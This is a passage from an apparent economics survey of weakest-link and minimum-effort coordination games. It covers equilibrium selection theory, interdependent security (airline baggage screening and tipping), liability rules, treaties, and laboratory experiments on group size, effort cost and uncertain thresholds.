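Real choices are more scattered than any equilibrium in which everyone picks the same number. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, allow for this with a *logit equilibrium*. Players choose every effort level with some probability, but they choose levels with higher expected payoffs more often. They also take correct account of the scatter in one another's choices. On a continuous scale, the density of choices at effort $e$ is

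$$f(e) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\pi^e(e)}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\pi^e(e)$ is the expected payoff and $\mu$ measures the noise. When $\mu$ is very large, players choose almost at random. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, they come closer to always playing a best response.

Let $F(e)$ be the share of choices at or below $e$. Slightly more effort at $e$ raises the group's minimum only if the other $n - 1$ players are all above $e$, so the density satisfies

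$$\mu \frac{f'(e)}{f(e)} = b\,[1 - F(e)]^{n-1} - c.$$

The right-hand side is the earlier comparison of the benefit and cost of one more unit of effort. In a pair with $c/b = 1/4$, the frequency of choices rises with effort until only a quarter of choices are higher. In a group of 15 with the standard payoffs, it starts to fall once 5 per cent of choices are lower, so the most common effort is near the bottom of the range that players use.

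Anderson and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one logit equilibrium for each level of noise, and that efforts fall when either the cost or the number of players increases. The equilibrium maximises a *stochastic potential*, which is the expected value of $V$ plus $\mu$ times the entropy of the players' choices, a measure of how spread out they are. As the noise vanishes, the entropy term disappears and the equilibrium maximises $V$ alone. With noise, lowering the cost of a precaution raises effort, but not necessarily to the maximum. Goeree and Holt later tested this prediction in the laboratory.

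Players can reach the logit equilibrium without solving any equations. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), the same three economists model people who keep adjusting their choices towards higher payoffs, with random errors. They show that this process is stable in every game that has a potential function. In the minimum-effort game, it settles into the logit equilibrium.

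The uniqueness result relies on a continuous scale of effort. Yi (*A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, 1999) notes that with a finite number of effort levels, there are several logit equilibria once the noise is small enough, and any strict Nash equilibrium can be the limit of some sequence of them. The logit model may therefore still give more than one prediction for a precaution that parties either adopt or don't.

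Yi also shows that the result depends on the form of the costs. In Yi's version, a player whose effort differs from the group's minimum pays a penalty proportional to the *square* of the difference, instead of a constant cost per unit of effort. As the noise vanishes, the logit equilibrium then approaches the most efficient outcome, even under the weakest-link rule. The penalty for going a tenth of a unit above the minimum is only a hundredth of the penalty for going a full unit above it, so small upward errors barely reduce a player's payoff. Small downward errors reduce it much more because they lower the minimum. The prediction of low effort in large groups thus applies to precautions for which even a little extra care has a real cost.

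Small doubts about payoffs can also favour low effort. Crawford describes a 1993 model by Carlsson and van Damme in which each player has slightly different, private information about the payoff of low effort. When these differences are tiny, players who rule out inferior choices step by step are left with only low effort. Crawford doubts that this explains much real behaviour, because it requires far longer chains of reasoning than experimental subjects usually manage.

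### Rare mistakes and stochastic stability

Some theorists ask instead which effort level a group would play most often if it repeated the game many times and its members occasionally made mistakes. In Riechmann's *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games* (2005), all players match the lowest effort from the previous period, except that each has a small, independent chance $\varepsilon$ of choosing at random. One random choice can lower the minimum, and everyone else then matches it. The minimum rises only if all $n$ players choose at random in the same period and all pick a higher effort.

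If $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred, at least one player in a group of 15 chooses at random in about 14 per cent of periods, but all 15 do so in only about one period in $10^{30}$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the share of time the group spends at the lowest effort approaches 100 per cent. Theorists call such an equilibrium *stochastically stable*. Riedl and colleagues prove the same result for the standard payoffs and use it as the benchmark for their experiments.

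Riechmann's model selects the lowest effort for every group size and for any cost below the benefit, but it predicts that high-effort equilibria last longer in small groups. If every random choice were a low one, universal high effort would last about 50 periods on average in a pair and about 7 in a group of 15. This difference may matter more than the eventual outcome for a precaution that only has to work for a limited time.

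The results for pairs depend on the model's setup. Bagnoli and Negroni (2013), in *The evolution of conventions in minimum effort games*, let two players differ in productivity and in their share of the output. They find that the stochastically stable equilibria are exactly those with the highest potential, so the cost of effort does matter in their model. They also prove that this equivalence can fail with more than two players.

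The prediction of low effort also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every equilibrium, which the payoffs alone cannot justify. Crawford cites a 1996 proof by Bergin and Lipman that if the rate of mistakes can differ between equilibria, any equilibrium can be the stable one under some pattern of rates. For example, a group that experimented often when things were going badly and seldom when they were going well could spend most of its time at high effort.

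### Learning and lock-in

In Crawford's own model, the mistakes die out as players learn to predict one another. They start with different expectations, and each then adjusts according to

$$x_{i,t} = \beta y_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)x_{i,t-1} + \zeta_{i,t}.$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s effort in period $t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is the lowest effort in the group in the previous period. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly players respond to that minimum. The random term $\zeta_{i,t}$, which shrinks over time, reflects differences in how they interpret it.

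Without the random terms, the minimum would never change after the first period, because players above it would move towards it but not past it. With them, somebody usually goes lower than the last minimum, and the rest then adjust towards that player. The random terms average zero across players, but the lowest is below zero on average. If they follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean with 15 players and 1.42 with eight. The group's effort therefore drifts down, more strongly in larger groups, until the players' expectations agree.

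The drift can be large. For big groups in the 1990 experiment, Crawford estimated an average starting level of 5.45 and a $\beta$ of 0.25. The dispersion of beliefs, added up over all periods, was very probably at least 10, so the predicted final effort is at most $5.45 - 0.25 \times 10 \times 1.74 = 1.10$, close to the bottom of the scale. Crawford shows that players who instead meet in pairs, with a new partner each period, should aim at the median effort in the population. Random differences above and below the median cancel out, so the model predicts no drift.

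Crawford compares the large-group case to a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. Everyone wants it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for colleagues. Because members cannot predict when the others will arrive, they come a little later each time. Eventually they learn when to expect each other, but by then they have settled on a later time than any of them would have preferred.

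The model gives a probability for each final outcome instead of predicting a single one. Once the random terms have faded, the group stays at whatever level it has reached, so an accident in an early period can have a permanent effect. Stochastic stability assumes that mistakes never stop, so a group's early history eventually stops mattering. Crawford allows that such randomness could be realistic if new players keep arriving or new uncertainties arise each period.

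### The case for the best equilibrium

Hirshleifer and Varian expected groups to do better than most of these models suggest. In a small group with a cheap precaution, where $nc$ is less than $b$, the potential function also selects the best equilibrium, so the disagreement concerns larger groups and more expensive precautions. Varian's basic argument is payoff dominance. Every player prefers the best equilibrium, so he considers it "natural to think of it as the likely outcome". Crawford grants that players who could predict one another perfectly would have no reason to settle for a worse equilibrium.

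In their other argument, players move one after another and can see the earlier choices. With two players, the second does best to match the first. The first player knows this and so effectively chooses the level for both, which makes 7 the best choice in the standard game. In a larger group, the last player matches the lowest effort so far, the player before that anticipates this, and so on back to the first. Varian shows that this sequential game has only one equilibrium, the most secure of the simultaneous game's equilibria. If some players value security less than others, this is the level at which the player who values security least would stop.

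If a group can arrange to move in sequence, this result is a strong reason to expect the best equilibrium, even without penalties or an agreement. According to Varian, Hirshleifer used it as a reason to treat the best equilibrium as the reasonable one in general. That goes too far, because players who move simultaneously can't observe each other's choices before making their own.

When players move in sequence, the early ones still face some doubt, but each visible high choice makes the next one less risky. The first of 15 players relies on 14 others to respond sensibly, so with the standard payoffs each of them must be about 95 per cent reliable, as before. If everyone so far has chosen 7, the eighth player relies on only seven others, who must each be 91 per cent reliable, and the fourteenth relies on one, who needs to be only 50 per cent reliable. The last player then faces no doubt, and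 earns 130 by choosing 7 or 70 by choosing 1. If a player visibly chooses a low number, everyone who moves later does best to match it.

The argument also requires that players can check earlier choices and that nobody can secretly reverse one. On Anarchia, a finished dike would meet both conditions, but a neighbour's promise to build one would not.

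## Theory: unequal actors, shared risk and agreements

Players in the standard minimum-effort game agree on the best outcome because they have the same costs and benefits, but the parties to a real safety measure usually have different ones. A bank has more to lose from a break-in to a shared network than a corner shop, and a rich country can pay for disease surveillance more easily than a poor one. Such parties may disagree about how much protection is worth having, and if they do, trust alone will not bring them to the best outcome for the group.

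Varian models a system that works with probability $P(x)$, where $x$ is the lowest effort that anyone supplies. More effort makes the system more reliable, but each further unit adds less. Player $i$ values a working system at $v_i$ and pays $c_i$ per unit of effort, so the expected payoff is

$$v_i \, P(\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)) - c_i x_i.$$

Every player has a ceiling, the effort beyond which the cost of another unit would exceed its benefit even if everyone else matched it. Up to that ceiling, a player's best response is to match the lowest effort among the others. In the best equilibrium, every player's effort therefore equals the lowest ceiling in the group, which belongs to the player with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$.

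For example, suppose two firms share a network that each values at 100 when it works, and $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$. A firm's ceiling corresponds to a reliability of $1 - c_i/v_i$. A firm that pays 10 per unit of effort wants the network to be 90 per cent reliable, while one that pays 40 would stop at 60 per cent. The best equilibrium is 60 per cent, even if the firms trust each other completely. Their combined payoff is highest at 75 per cent. Moving to that level would raise the low-cost firm's payoff from 50.8 to 61.1 but lower the high-cost firm's from 23.3 to 19.5, so the high-cost firm would refuse.

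When firms' costs differ, adding firms lowers the highest reliability the group can sustain in equilibrium. Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. The best equilibrium then has an average reliability of 67 per cent with two firms and 55 per cent with nine, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm with very high costs. The reliability that maximises the combined payoff depends on the average cost instead of the highest, so it averages 75 per cent at any group size. Large groups also face strategic uncertainty, whether or not their members' costs differ.

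### Why a negligence standard works better than strict liability

Under strict liability, a party must pay for another's loss however careful it was. Suppose the low-cost firm must pay the high-cost firm 100 whenever the network fails. The high-cost firm then has 100 whether the network works or not, so it takes no care. This may do no harm under the summation rule, because the party with the lowest costs should make all the effort anyway, but it leaves the network unprotected under the weakest-link rule, where the lowest effort sets the level of protection. If each firm had to compensate the other, the payments would cancel and neither firm's incentives would change.

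Suppose the court instead applies a negligence rule and sets the standard of care at the effort that gives 75 per cent reliability. The low-cost firm meets it. The high-cost firm earns 19.5 if it also complies. If it falls just short, it has a 25 per cent chance of owing 100, and its expected payoff drops to −5.5. At 60 per cent reliability, which it would prefer without the rule, its expected payoff would be −16.7.

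The general reason is that a negligent firm bears both firms' losses. Below the standard, another unit of effort raises reliability by $P'(x)$, which is worth $(v_1 + v_2)P'(x)$ to the firm, more than the unit costs. The firm therefore raises its effort to the standard, where its liability ends, and has no reason to go further. A firm that meets the standard receives compensation only if the other is negligent, so it can't reduce its effort at the other's expense. The court needs to know both firms' costs and benefits to set the right standard.

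### Interdependent security

In Varian's model, one party's neglect cancels any extra care that the others take. Often, though, each party can partly control its own risk, and a careless neighbour only adds to it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this situation in *Interdependent Security*. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags. Even if it does, it may receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened in the Lockerbie bombing of 1988.

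Two identical airlines each choose whether to screen bags. An airline that does not screen has a probability $p$ of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a probability $q$ of transferring a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. Such a disaster costs the victim $L$. Screening costs $c$ and removes an airline's direct risk, but does not protect it from bags transferred by the other airline. The table shows one airline's expected cost.

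| | The other airline screens | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | $c$ | $c + qL$ |
| **Do not screen** | $pL$ | $pL + (1-p)qL$ |

The factor $(1-p)$ appears because a transferred bomb does extra damage only if the airline's own bags have not already caused a disaster. Comparing the two rows shows that screening reduces an airline's expected loss by $pL$ if the other airline also screens, but by only $pL - pqL = p(1-q)L$ if the other does not. The difference, $pqL$, is the expected loss from cases in which a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

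Both airlines will therefore screen if $c$ is below $p(1-q)L$, and neither will if $c$ is above $pL$. When $c$ is between these values, there are two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does.

Kunreuther and Heal give an example with $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.1$, $L = 1000$ and $c = 185$, which puts the cost between the two limits of 180 and 200. Each airline pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does. If only one screens, its expected cost is 285 and the other's is 200. Screening therefore saves an airline 15 if the other also screens and loses it 5 if the other does not, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the other screens is above 25 per cent. The equilibrium in which both screen is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so modest reassurance should be enough to bring it about.

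A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would also work, because each airline would then screen whatever the other did. Neither would end up paying the fine, whereas a government would have to pay out a subsidy of the same size. Insurance can help if one company covers both airlines. A separate insurer that expects the other airline not to screen can cut its client's premium by only 180, less than screening costs. A single insurer can require both to screen and cut each premium by 200.

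However, the range of costs that produces two equilibria is narrow. If screening cost between 200 and 280, neither airline would screen, though both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not solve it. The range of costs that produces this dilemma is four times as wide as the range with two equilibria in this example, and $(1-p)/p$ times as wide in general, or 99 times if $p$ is 1 per cent. For rare disasters, interdependent security is therefore more likely to require penalties or subsidies than reassurance, unless protection costs just less than the direct loss it prevents.

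The number of actors matters mainly if a single failure can reach many of them. A bomb in a bag can explode only once, so with more airlines each one is less likely to receive it, whereas a computer virus can spread to every machine on a network. The table uses the same values of $p$, $q$ and $L$ and shows the cost below which an actor would protect itself even if nobody else did. The upper limit stays at 200.

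| Number of actors | Bags transferred between airlines | Virus on a network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

The figures come from $p\left(1 - \frac{q}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}L$ for airlines and $p(1-q)^{n-1}L$ for the network. With 50 computers, almost any precaution that costs less than 200 can end up being adopted by everyone or by no one. A fire in a block of flats is an intermediate case, because it usually reaches only the nearest floors. The relevant number is how many neighbours could spread a fire to a given flat.

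### Tipping

When actors differ, one of them may be able to move a whole group from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give an example in a more general paper, also called *Interdependent Security*, with three airlines and a loss of 1,000 from a disaster. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200. Without screening, each of the first two has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its own plane and a 10 per cent chance of destroying a plane of each other airline. For the third, these chances are 20 per cent and 30 per cent.

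If nobody else screens, screening is worth $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 63$ to either of the first two airlines and $200 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 162$ to the third. All three values are below the cost of screening, so nobody screens. If a regulator makes the third airline screen, the value to each of the others rises to at least $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, which is more than 85, so they screen as well. This effect is called *tipping*, and it reduces the expected cost from 433 to 85 for each of the first two airlines and from 352 to 200 for the third.

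The change can also spread in steps. If screening cost the second airline 95 instead of 85, it would not screen just because the third airline did. But the first airline would still follow the third, and screening would then be worth 100 to the second, so it would screen too. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

The first two airlines could profitably pay the third to start screening, since each would save 348. If the third expected nobody to follow, it would need a payment of 38, the gap between its cost of 200 and the benefit of 162. If it foresaw that they would follow, it would need no payment, since its own expected cost would fall by 152. In this example, the third airline's expectations therefore keep the group in the bad equilibrium. But even once the others screen, screening is worth exactly 200 to the third airline, so a slight rise in cost would give it a reason to stop.

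The *minimum critical coalition* is the smallest group whose protection would make everyone else want protection. Heal and Kunreuther show that if each actor spreads its risk evenly over the others, this coalition consists of the actors who impose the largest risks on the rest. They also conclude that it is the cheapest coalition to persuade, but their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. One dangerous airline could be more expensive to persuade than two smaller ones that together would have the same effect.

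Tipping also depends on the assumption that a second disaster adds little to the first. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, screening would be worth $pL$ whatever the other airlines did, so no airline's decision would affect another's.

In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz simulated tipping with 35,362 real flight reservations involving 122 airlines, using passenger transfers as a stand-in for baggage transfers. The smaller airlines ended up screening bags, but the 13 busiest, which received many transferred bags, did not. When Kearns and Ortiz made the three busiest screen fully, all the others did too. The pattern of transfers was real, but they assumed the risks and costs, and set the cost of screening at 90 per cent of the direct loss it would prevent. The simulation therefore shows that a few large airlines could tip a realistic network, but not how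 many a regulator would need in practice.

### When an attacker chooses the weakest target

A burglar or spammer may look for whoever is easiest to attack. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this the *weakest-target game*. The attacker always succeeds against the least protected player, or players if several tie, and leaves everyone else unharmed. A careful player therefore escapes harm because someone else is neglectful, whereas under the weakest-link rule that neglect would harm the careful player too.

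This game has no equilibrium in which each player picks a fixed level of protection. Suppose the expected loss from an attack is 100 and full protection costs 20. If all players buy half protection for 10 each, they tie and the attack harms all of them. Any one of them could escape by spending slightly more, and the others would then want to overtake that player. If they all buy full protection, they tie again and the attack still succeeds, so each would rather save the 20. An equilibrium exists in which players choose their protection at random, but they nearly always spend more than is best for the group. The cheapest arrangement is to leave one target exposed and give everyone else barely more protection. The target can be a decoy computer, known as a honeypot.

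A safety floor that raises everyone's protection equally would not help against such an attacker. It can help if protection stops attacks, as in a second version of the game, where a fully protected player is safe even when tied for least protected. Everyone choosing full protection can then be an equilibrium if full protection costs no more than private measures to limit the damage, such as backups.

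Tipping is also easier in the airline model when attackers avoid protected targets. Heal and Kunreuther point out that each airline that starts screening increases the danger to those that do not, which gives them a further reason to start.

### Protection that needs no partner

Some parties can reduce their own losses without relying on others, for instance by backing up their data. Grossklags and colleagues add this option to the weakest-link game. Suppose an attack has an expected cost of 100, full protection costs 20 and a complete backup costs 40. Shared protection is then better than a backup only if everyone is at least 75 per cent protected. Somebody in a large group is likely to neglect protection, so the group tends to end up with backups, even though full protection would cost half as much.

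Complete private protection can even reverse the incentive. Heal and Kunreuther use the example of a perfect vaccine against a disease that people can catch from the environment or from each other. With the earlier numbers, and with $p$ now the risk from the environment, vaccination is worth 200 to a person whose neighbour is vaccinated and 280 to one whose neighbour is not. If it costs between 200 and 280, exactly one of the two gets vaccinated. Tipping is impossible because one person's vaccination reduces the other's incentive to get vaccinated. The same is true of airlines that inspect transferred bags as well as their own.

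Brooks thinks most standard examples of weakest-link problems allow some such escape. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because it was fast enough to avoid submarines. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest collapsing.

Brooks also uses the two-owner island to challenge the standard conclusions about agreements. If one owner cares little about floods, a dike around the other's half may be worth more than a common dike around the whole shore. If both care enough, they can divide the savings from a common dike so that both gain. In the standard account, an agreement helps by removing the owners' doubts about each other, but on Brooks's island it also makes protection cheaper.

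Brooks is right that fewer cases fit the weakest-link rule than the literature suggests. But the historical examples are brief, and they also show that escaping the weakest link can have serious drawbacks. Most merchant ships could not outrun a submarine, so they were safer in a convoy than alone.

### Paying for the weak actor's protection

In the two-firm example, moving from 60 to 75 per cent reliability would bring the low-cost firm 10.3 and cost the high-cost firm 3.8. Both would be better off if the low-cost firm paid the high-cost firm any amount between these figures, but only for making the extra effort. Unconditional cash would not persuade the high-cost firm to make that effort, because it would not change what effort costs the firm or what a working network is worth to it.

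The low-cost firm could also supply the other firm's protection itself. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, cite earlier work by Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler on help given as money and in kind. Help in kind has an advantage when the helper is better at the task. If the low-cost firm can do the other's work at its own price of 10, each unit of protection for the whole network costs it 20. It would then pay for a reliability of 80 per cent even if the other firm did nothing, and would earn 47.8 instead of zero.

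But the high-cost firm now has a reason to do nothing. If it knows that the other firm will make up any shortfall, it can have a network that is 80 per cent reliable without paying anything. The weakest-link rule no longer applies once one party can compensate for another's neglect, and free-riding becomes possible again. The other firm could avoid this by offering help only if the high-cost firm makes a minimum contribution, but the high-cost firm would have to believe that it would otherwise get no help.

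### Treaties and automatic promises

If countries are identical, a treaty under the weakest-link rule needs no penalties and only has to establish what each country can expect the others to do. If countries are unequal, the treaty may also have to raise protection above the level at which the least willing country would prefer to stop, and somebody must then pay that country to go further.

Compensation can create another free-rider problem, because each country that would pay it prefers to leave the payment to others. Suppose there are three countries with the same benefits as the two firms, two with costs of 10 and one with a cost of 40. Their combined payoff is highest at 80 per cent reliability. If the two low-cost countries share the cost of compensating the third, each earns 60.0. If one of them leaves the treaty, the remaining two maximise their combined payoff at 75 per cent. The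 country that left matches their effort, pays no compensation and earns 61.1. The other low-cost country would stay in the smaller treaty, because it would still earn 57.3, compared with 50.8 without any treaty.

The countries could prevent this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only if all three join. A low-cost country that stayed out would then earn 50.8 instead of 61.1, so it would do better to join. This works only if the other two would really abandon a smaller treaty that still benefits them.

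*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* proposes a way to make conditional promises binding. Each player deposits money and commits to a rule for how much to invest given any combination of investments by the others. A program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, then finds a set of investments consistent with all the rules and carries it out. The recommended rule for a weakest-link game is to match the lowest investment among the others.

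If everyone in the standard seven-level game promises to match the minimum, every common level is consistent with the promises. All players prefer level 7, so the program can select it. If one player commits to level 3 whatever the others do, the program moves everyone else to 3 as well. A player who promises to match the minimum never invests more than the others, so always earns at least the 70 cents that level 1 guarantees. In principle, even a large group of strangers could reach the best equilibrium on the first attempt.

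Matching the minimum is not always the best promise. Suppose another player promises level 6 in return for level 7 but only level 1 otherwise. If the first player promises to match, the only outcome consistent with both promises is level 1, which pays 70. Committing to level 7 regardless would earn the first player 110. The paper proves that matching is the best response to every set of promises that never fall as the others invest more, but only if the benefit of effort barely exceeds its cost. The standard payoffs, in which the benefit is twice the cost, do not meet this condition.

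A program can move money out of a deposit, but it cannot make a laboratory follow its safety procedures. A promise to match others' effort also does not increase the maximum effort that any actor is willing to make. In the example with two firms, the high-cost firm would still promise no more than the effort that gives 60 per cent reliability.

### When nobody knows the others' costs

All these remedies are easier to design if everyone knows the others' costs and benefits. Barbieri and Malueg study what happens when each player knows only their own cost. For example, two countries might be trying to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons, while each has secret intelligence that affects how much effort it is willing to make.

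In their model, players with higher costs contribute less. An extra unit from a player with cost $c$ therefore raises the minimum only if all the others have lower costs. If $F(c)$ is the probability that any one of them does, a player who contributes $g$ in the best equilibrium typically satisfies

$$B'(g) \times F(c)^{n-1} = c,$$

where $B'(g)$ is the benefit of one more unit. Since the extra unit may be wasted, players stop short of the level they would like.

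In one of their examples, the benefit of another unit is $1 - g$ and costs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose low costs are more common, with $F(c) = \sqrt{c}$. Two players who both have a cost of 0.25 would each like a level of 0.75, but each contributes only 0.5 because neither knows the other's cost. Averaged over all possible costs, two players provide one third of a unit, compared with half a unit if they knew each other's costs. With three players, the formula becomes $(1 - g) \times c = c$, so nobody contributes anything, although they would provide 0.4 of a unit on average if they knew each other's costs.

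This differs from coordination failure because it affects even the best equilibrium. Players who are sure which equilibrium the others are playing still do not know how much the others will contribute. In a pair, if one player's costs are likely to be higher, the other player also contributes less.

Barbieri and Malueg find that full disclosure solves the problem, even if players cannot verify each other's reports. If all players reveal their costs, they can settle on the level that the player with the highest cost prefers. That player has no reason to lie, because a false report would either leave the level unchanged or move it away from the one they prefer. The others would like a higher level, but reporting a lower cost would not change it, and reporting a higher one could only reduce it.

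Partial disclosure is less reliable. If the countries can reveal only whether their costs are likely to be high or low, perhaps to protect their intelligence sources, each gains by reporting low costs, because the other will then contribute more. The result for full disclosure also assumes no payments between the parties. A high-cost party that expects compensation for extra effort has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and the others may then pay too much or decide that a higher level of protection is not worth buying.

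## Laboratory evidence: how coordination fails

The theories differ even on the simplest case, in which identical players know the payoffs and cannot talk to one another. Van Huyck and colleagues tested this case with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Groups of 14 to 16 played the seven-level game with the standard payoffs and learned the lowest effort in their group after each round. Some groups stopped after ten rounds. Others went on to further stages, which the experimenters announced only just before each began. The results in the table come from Crawford's account.

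| Stage | Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten rounds | 14 to 16 | 10 cents | 72% at the lowest effort by the last round |
| 2. Five rounds | The same group | Nothing | 84% at the highest effort in the first round, 96% by the last |
| 3. Five rounds | The same group | 10 cents | 84% at the lowest effort by the last round |
| 4a. Pairs, new partner each round | 2 | 10 cents | Varied choices with no clear trend |
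| 4b. Pairs, same partner throughout | 2 | 10 cents | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |

Goeree and Holt report that in large groups with costly effort, over three quarters of subjects chose the lowest effort level by the last round.

The second stage makes it unlikely that subjects misunderstood the game. When effort was free, a player could not lose by choosing 7, and nearly everyone chose it. When the cost returned, the same people dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had recently chosen high effort. Their earlier coordination was also less reliable than it looks, because if each of 15 players independently chooses 7 with a probability of 96 per cent, there is only a 54 per cent chance that all of them do.

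Most people who played with a fixed partner reached the best equilibrium, even though they had just watched a large group fail. A player who chooses 7 while the partner chooses 1 earns 60 cents less than by matching, but recovers the loss in the first round in which both choose 7. If partners change every round, someone else may benefit from what the partner learned. Crawford thinks only the fixed pairs considered how their choices would influence later rounds, while the other subjects used past results mainly to predict what people would do.

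The collapse in large groups is easy to reproduce. Devetag and Ortmann list several later experiments that found it with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and others that found it with similar payoffs. Telling subjects everyone's choices, instead of just the lowest, made little difference in the original experiment.

These results are consistent with Harrison and Hirshleifer's more encouraging findings about the weakest-link rule, because their subjects played in pairs, and pairs with a fixed partner also did well in the 1990 experiment.

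In a companion experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil replaced the minimum with the median effort in groups of nine. Nearly every group stayed at its initial median rather than falling to the lowest effort. The median rule may explain part of this, since one low choice hardly moves a median, but Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs had also changed: the penalty for missing the median grew with the square of the distance, and some payoffs were negative. Goeree and Holt later ran a median game with three players, a constant cost per unit of effort, and effort choices from 110 to 170. Average effort ended at 157 when the cost was 0.1 per unit, at 136 and 138 in two sessions at 0.4, and at 113 at 0.6. A high cost of effort can therefore lower effort even when one player's low choice does not determine the group's outcome.

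### The cost of effort

The 1990 experiment compared an effort cost of zero with a cost of half the benefit. Its groups were so large that, at the higher cost, the potential function strongly favours the lowest effort. To study the effect of cost in a less extreme range, Goeree and Holt had University of Virginia students play in pairs. Each player received one cent per unit of the pair's lower effort and paid either a quarter or three quarters of a cent per unit of their own. Efforts again ran from 110 to 170, which excluded numbers such as 100 that might attract players just because they are round. Each of the six sessions had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners.

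The game has the same equilibria at both costs, and a player who matches the partner's last choice would behave the same way at either. In the first round, choices averaged close to the midpoint of 140 and did not differ significantly between the two costs. By the fifth round, they clearly differed. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. In those rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above the midpoint, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it.

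Results differed between sessions with the same effort cost. One of the three high-cost sessions began with unusually low choices and finished at 112, while the other two finished at 131 and 135. In two extra sessions of 20 rounds, effort stopped moving towards either end of the range after the sixth or seventh round.

The logit equilibrium predicts this pattern of separation without complete convergence. With the amount of noise that best fitted the data, the model gives average efforts of 154 and 126. This is a fairly easy test because the noise was fitted to the same choices, so Goeree and Holt used the same value to predict the results of new sessions with groups of three. For a cost of one half, the model predicted 129, and subjects finished close to that. For a cost of one tenth, it predicted 154, but effort rose to 170 and stayed there after the seventh round. With only one session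 at each cost, this difference may be due to chance, but it may also arise because the model doesn't allow players to become certain of one another and stop making mistakes.

### The number of players

According to Goeree and Holt, Knez and Camerer found in 1994 that coordination becomes steadily harder as groups grow, with the largest drop between two players and three. In a pair, each player only has to consider what the partner believes about them, but with a third player, each must also consider what the other two believe about each other. Knez and Camerer's finding concerned effort that cost half its benefit, and the three-person session with low effort costs shows that adding a third player is not always decisive. When effort costs half its benefit, adding players beyond the third still matters. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and found that the smaller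 groups coordinated more easily.

Riedl and colleagues tested groups of up to 24 players. In the fixed-group part of their experiment, eight groups of 8 students and three groups of 24 played the standard game in Maastricht for 30 rounds and could look up everyone's past choices.

The groups of 8 began with 64 per cent of players at the highest effort and an average effort of 5.66. Three groups later reached universal high effort for a stretch in the middle of the experiment, one held a minimum of 3 towards the end, and the other four approached the lowest effort. In one of the three successful groups, a single player began to reduce their effort in round 25, and all but two of the others followed. The potential function and stochastic stability both select the worst equilibrium for these payoffs. A group of 8 can still reach the best one, but it may not stay there.

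All three groups of 24 failed from the start. Only five of the 72 players chose the lowest effort, 1, in the first round, but every group had at least one of them, so the minimum was 1 in each group and stayed there for all 30 rounds. From the thirteenth round on, at least 90 per cent of players chose 1 or 2. Average earnings never exceeded 52.5 per cent of the maximum, which is less than the 54 per cent players would have earned if everyone had chosen 1 throughout. Information about past choices did not help, because nobody could use it to make the few low-effort players change. The results were very different in another part of the experiment, where players could refuse to interact with low-effort players.

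### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these games, players know exactly what each level of effort will achieve. But many precautions work only above a threshold that the parties may not know. Health authorities, for instance, may not know what vaccination rate will stop a new variant of a virus. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested how this uncertainty affects groups of ten under the weakest-link and summation rules.

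Each player had 20 tokens. The first ten a player gave up cost 10 euro cents each, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token given paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including the giver. If the group missed the threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to give at least the threshold number of tokens, which was either known to be 15 or equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. Under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach either a known threshold of 150 or an unknown one from 100 to 200.

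The precaution is cheap compared with the loss. Giving 15 tokens costs a player €2.75, net of the 5 cents that each token returns to its giver. With a known threshold under the weakest-link rule, giving 15 tokens is better than giving nothing if the chance that all nine others give at least 15 is above 18 per cent. If the others decide independently, this means each must be more than about 83 per cent likely to give that much.

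Equilibrium theory suggests that an uncertain threshold should reduce contributions under the summation rule. Each of the more expensive tokens costs its giver 45 cents after the return. Under summation, it raises the chance of success by only 1 in 101, which is worth 15 cents, so the only equilibrium with equal contributions is for everyone to give nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, if the other nine players give all their tokens, each expensive token raises the chance by 1 in 11, which is worth €1.36, so it remains an equilibrium for everyone to give all their tokens.

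The subjects, 580 students in Vienna, played twice. The first time, they could not communicate and received no feedback afterwards. The experimenters then formed new groups, in which each member proposed a group total and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding. The table shows the average probability that a group's contributions would reach the threshold.

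| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

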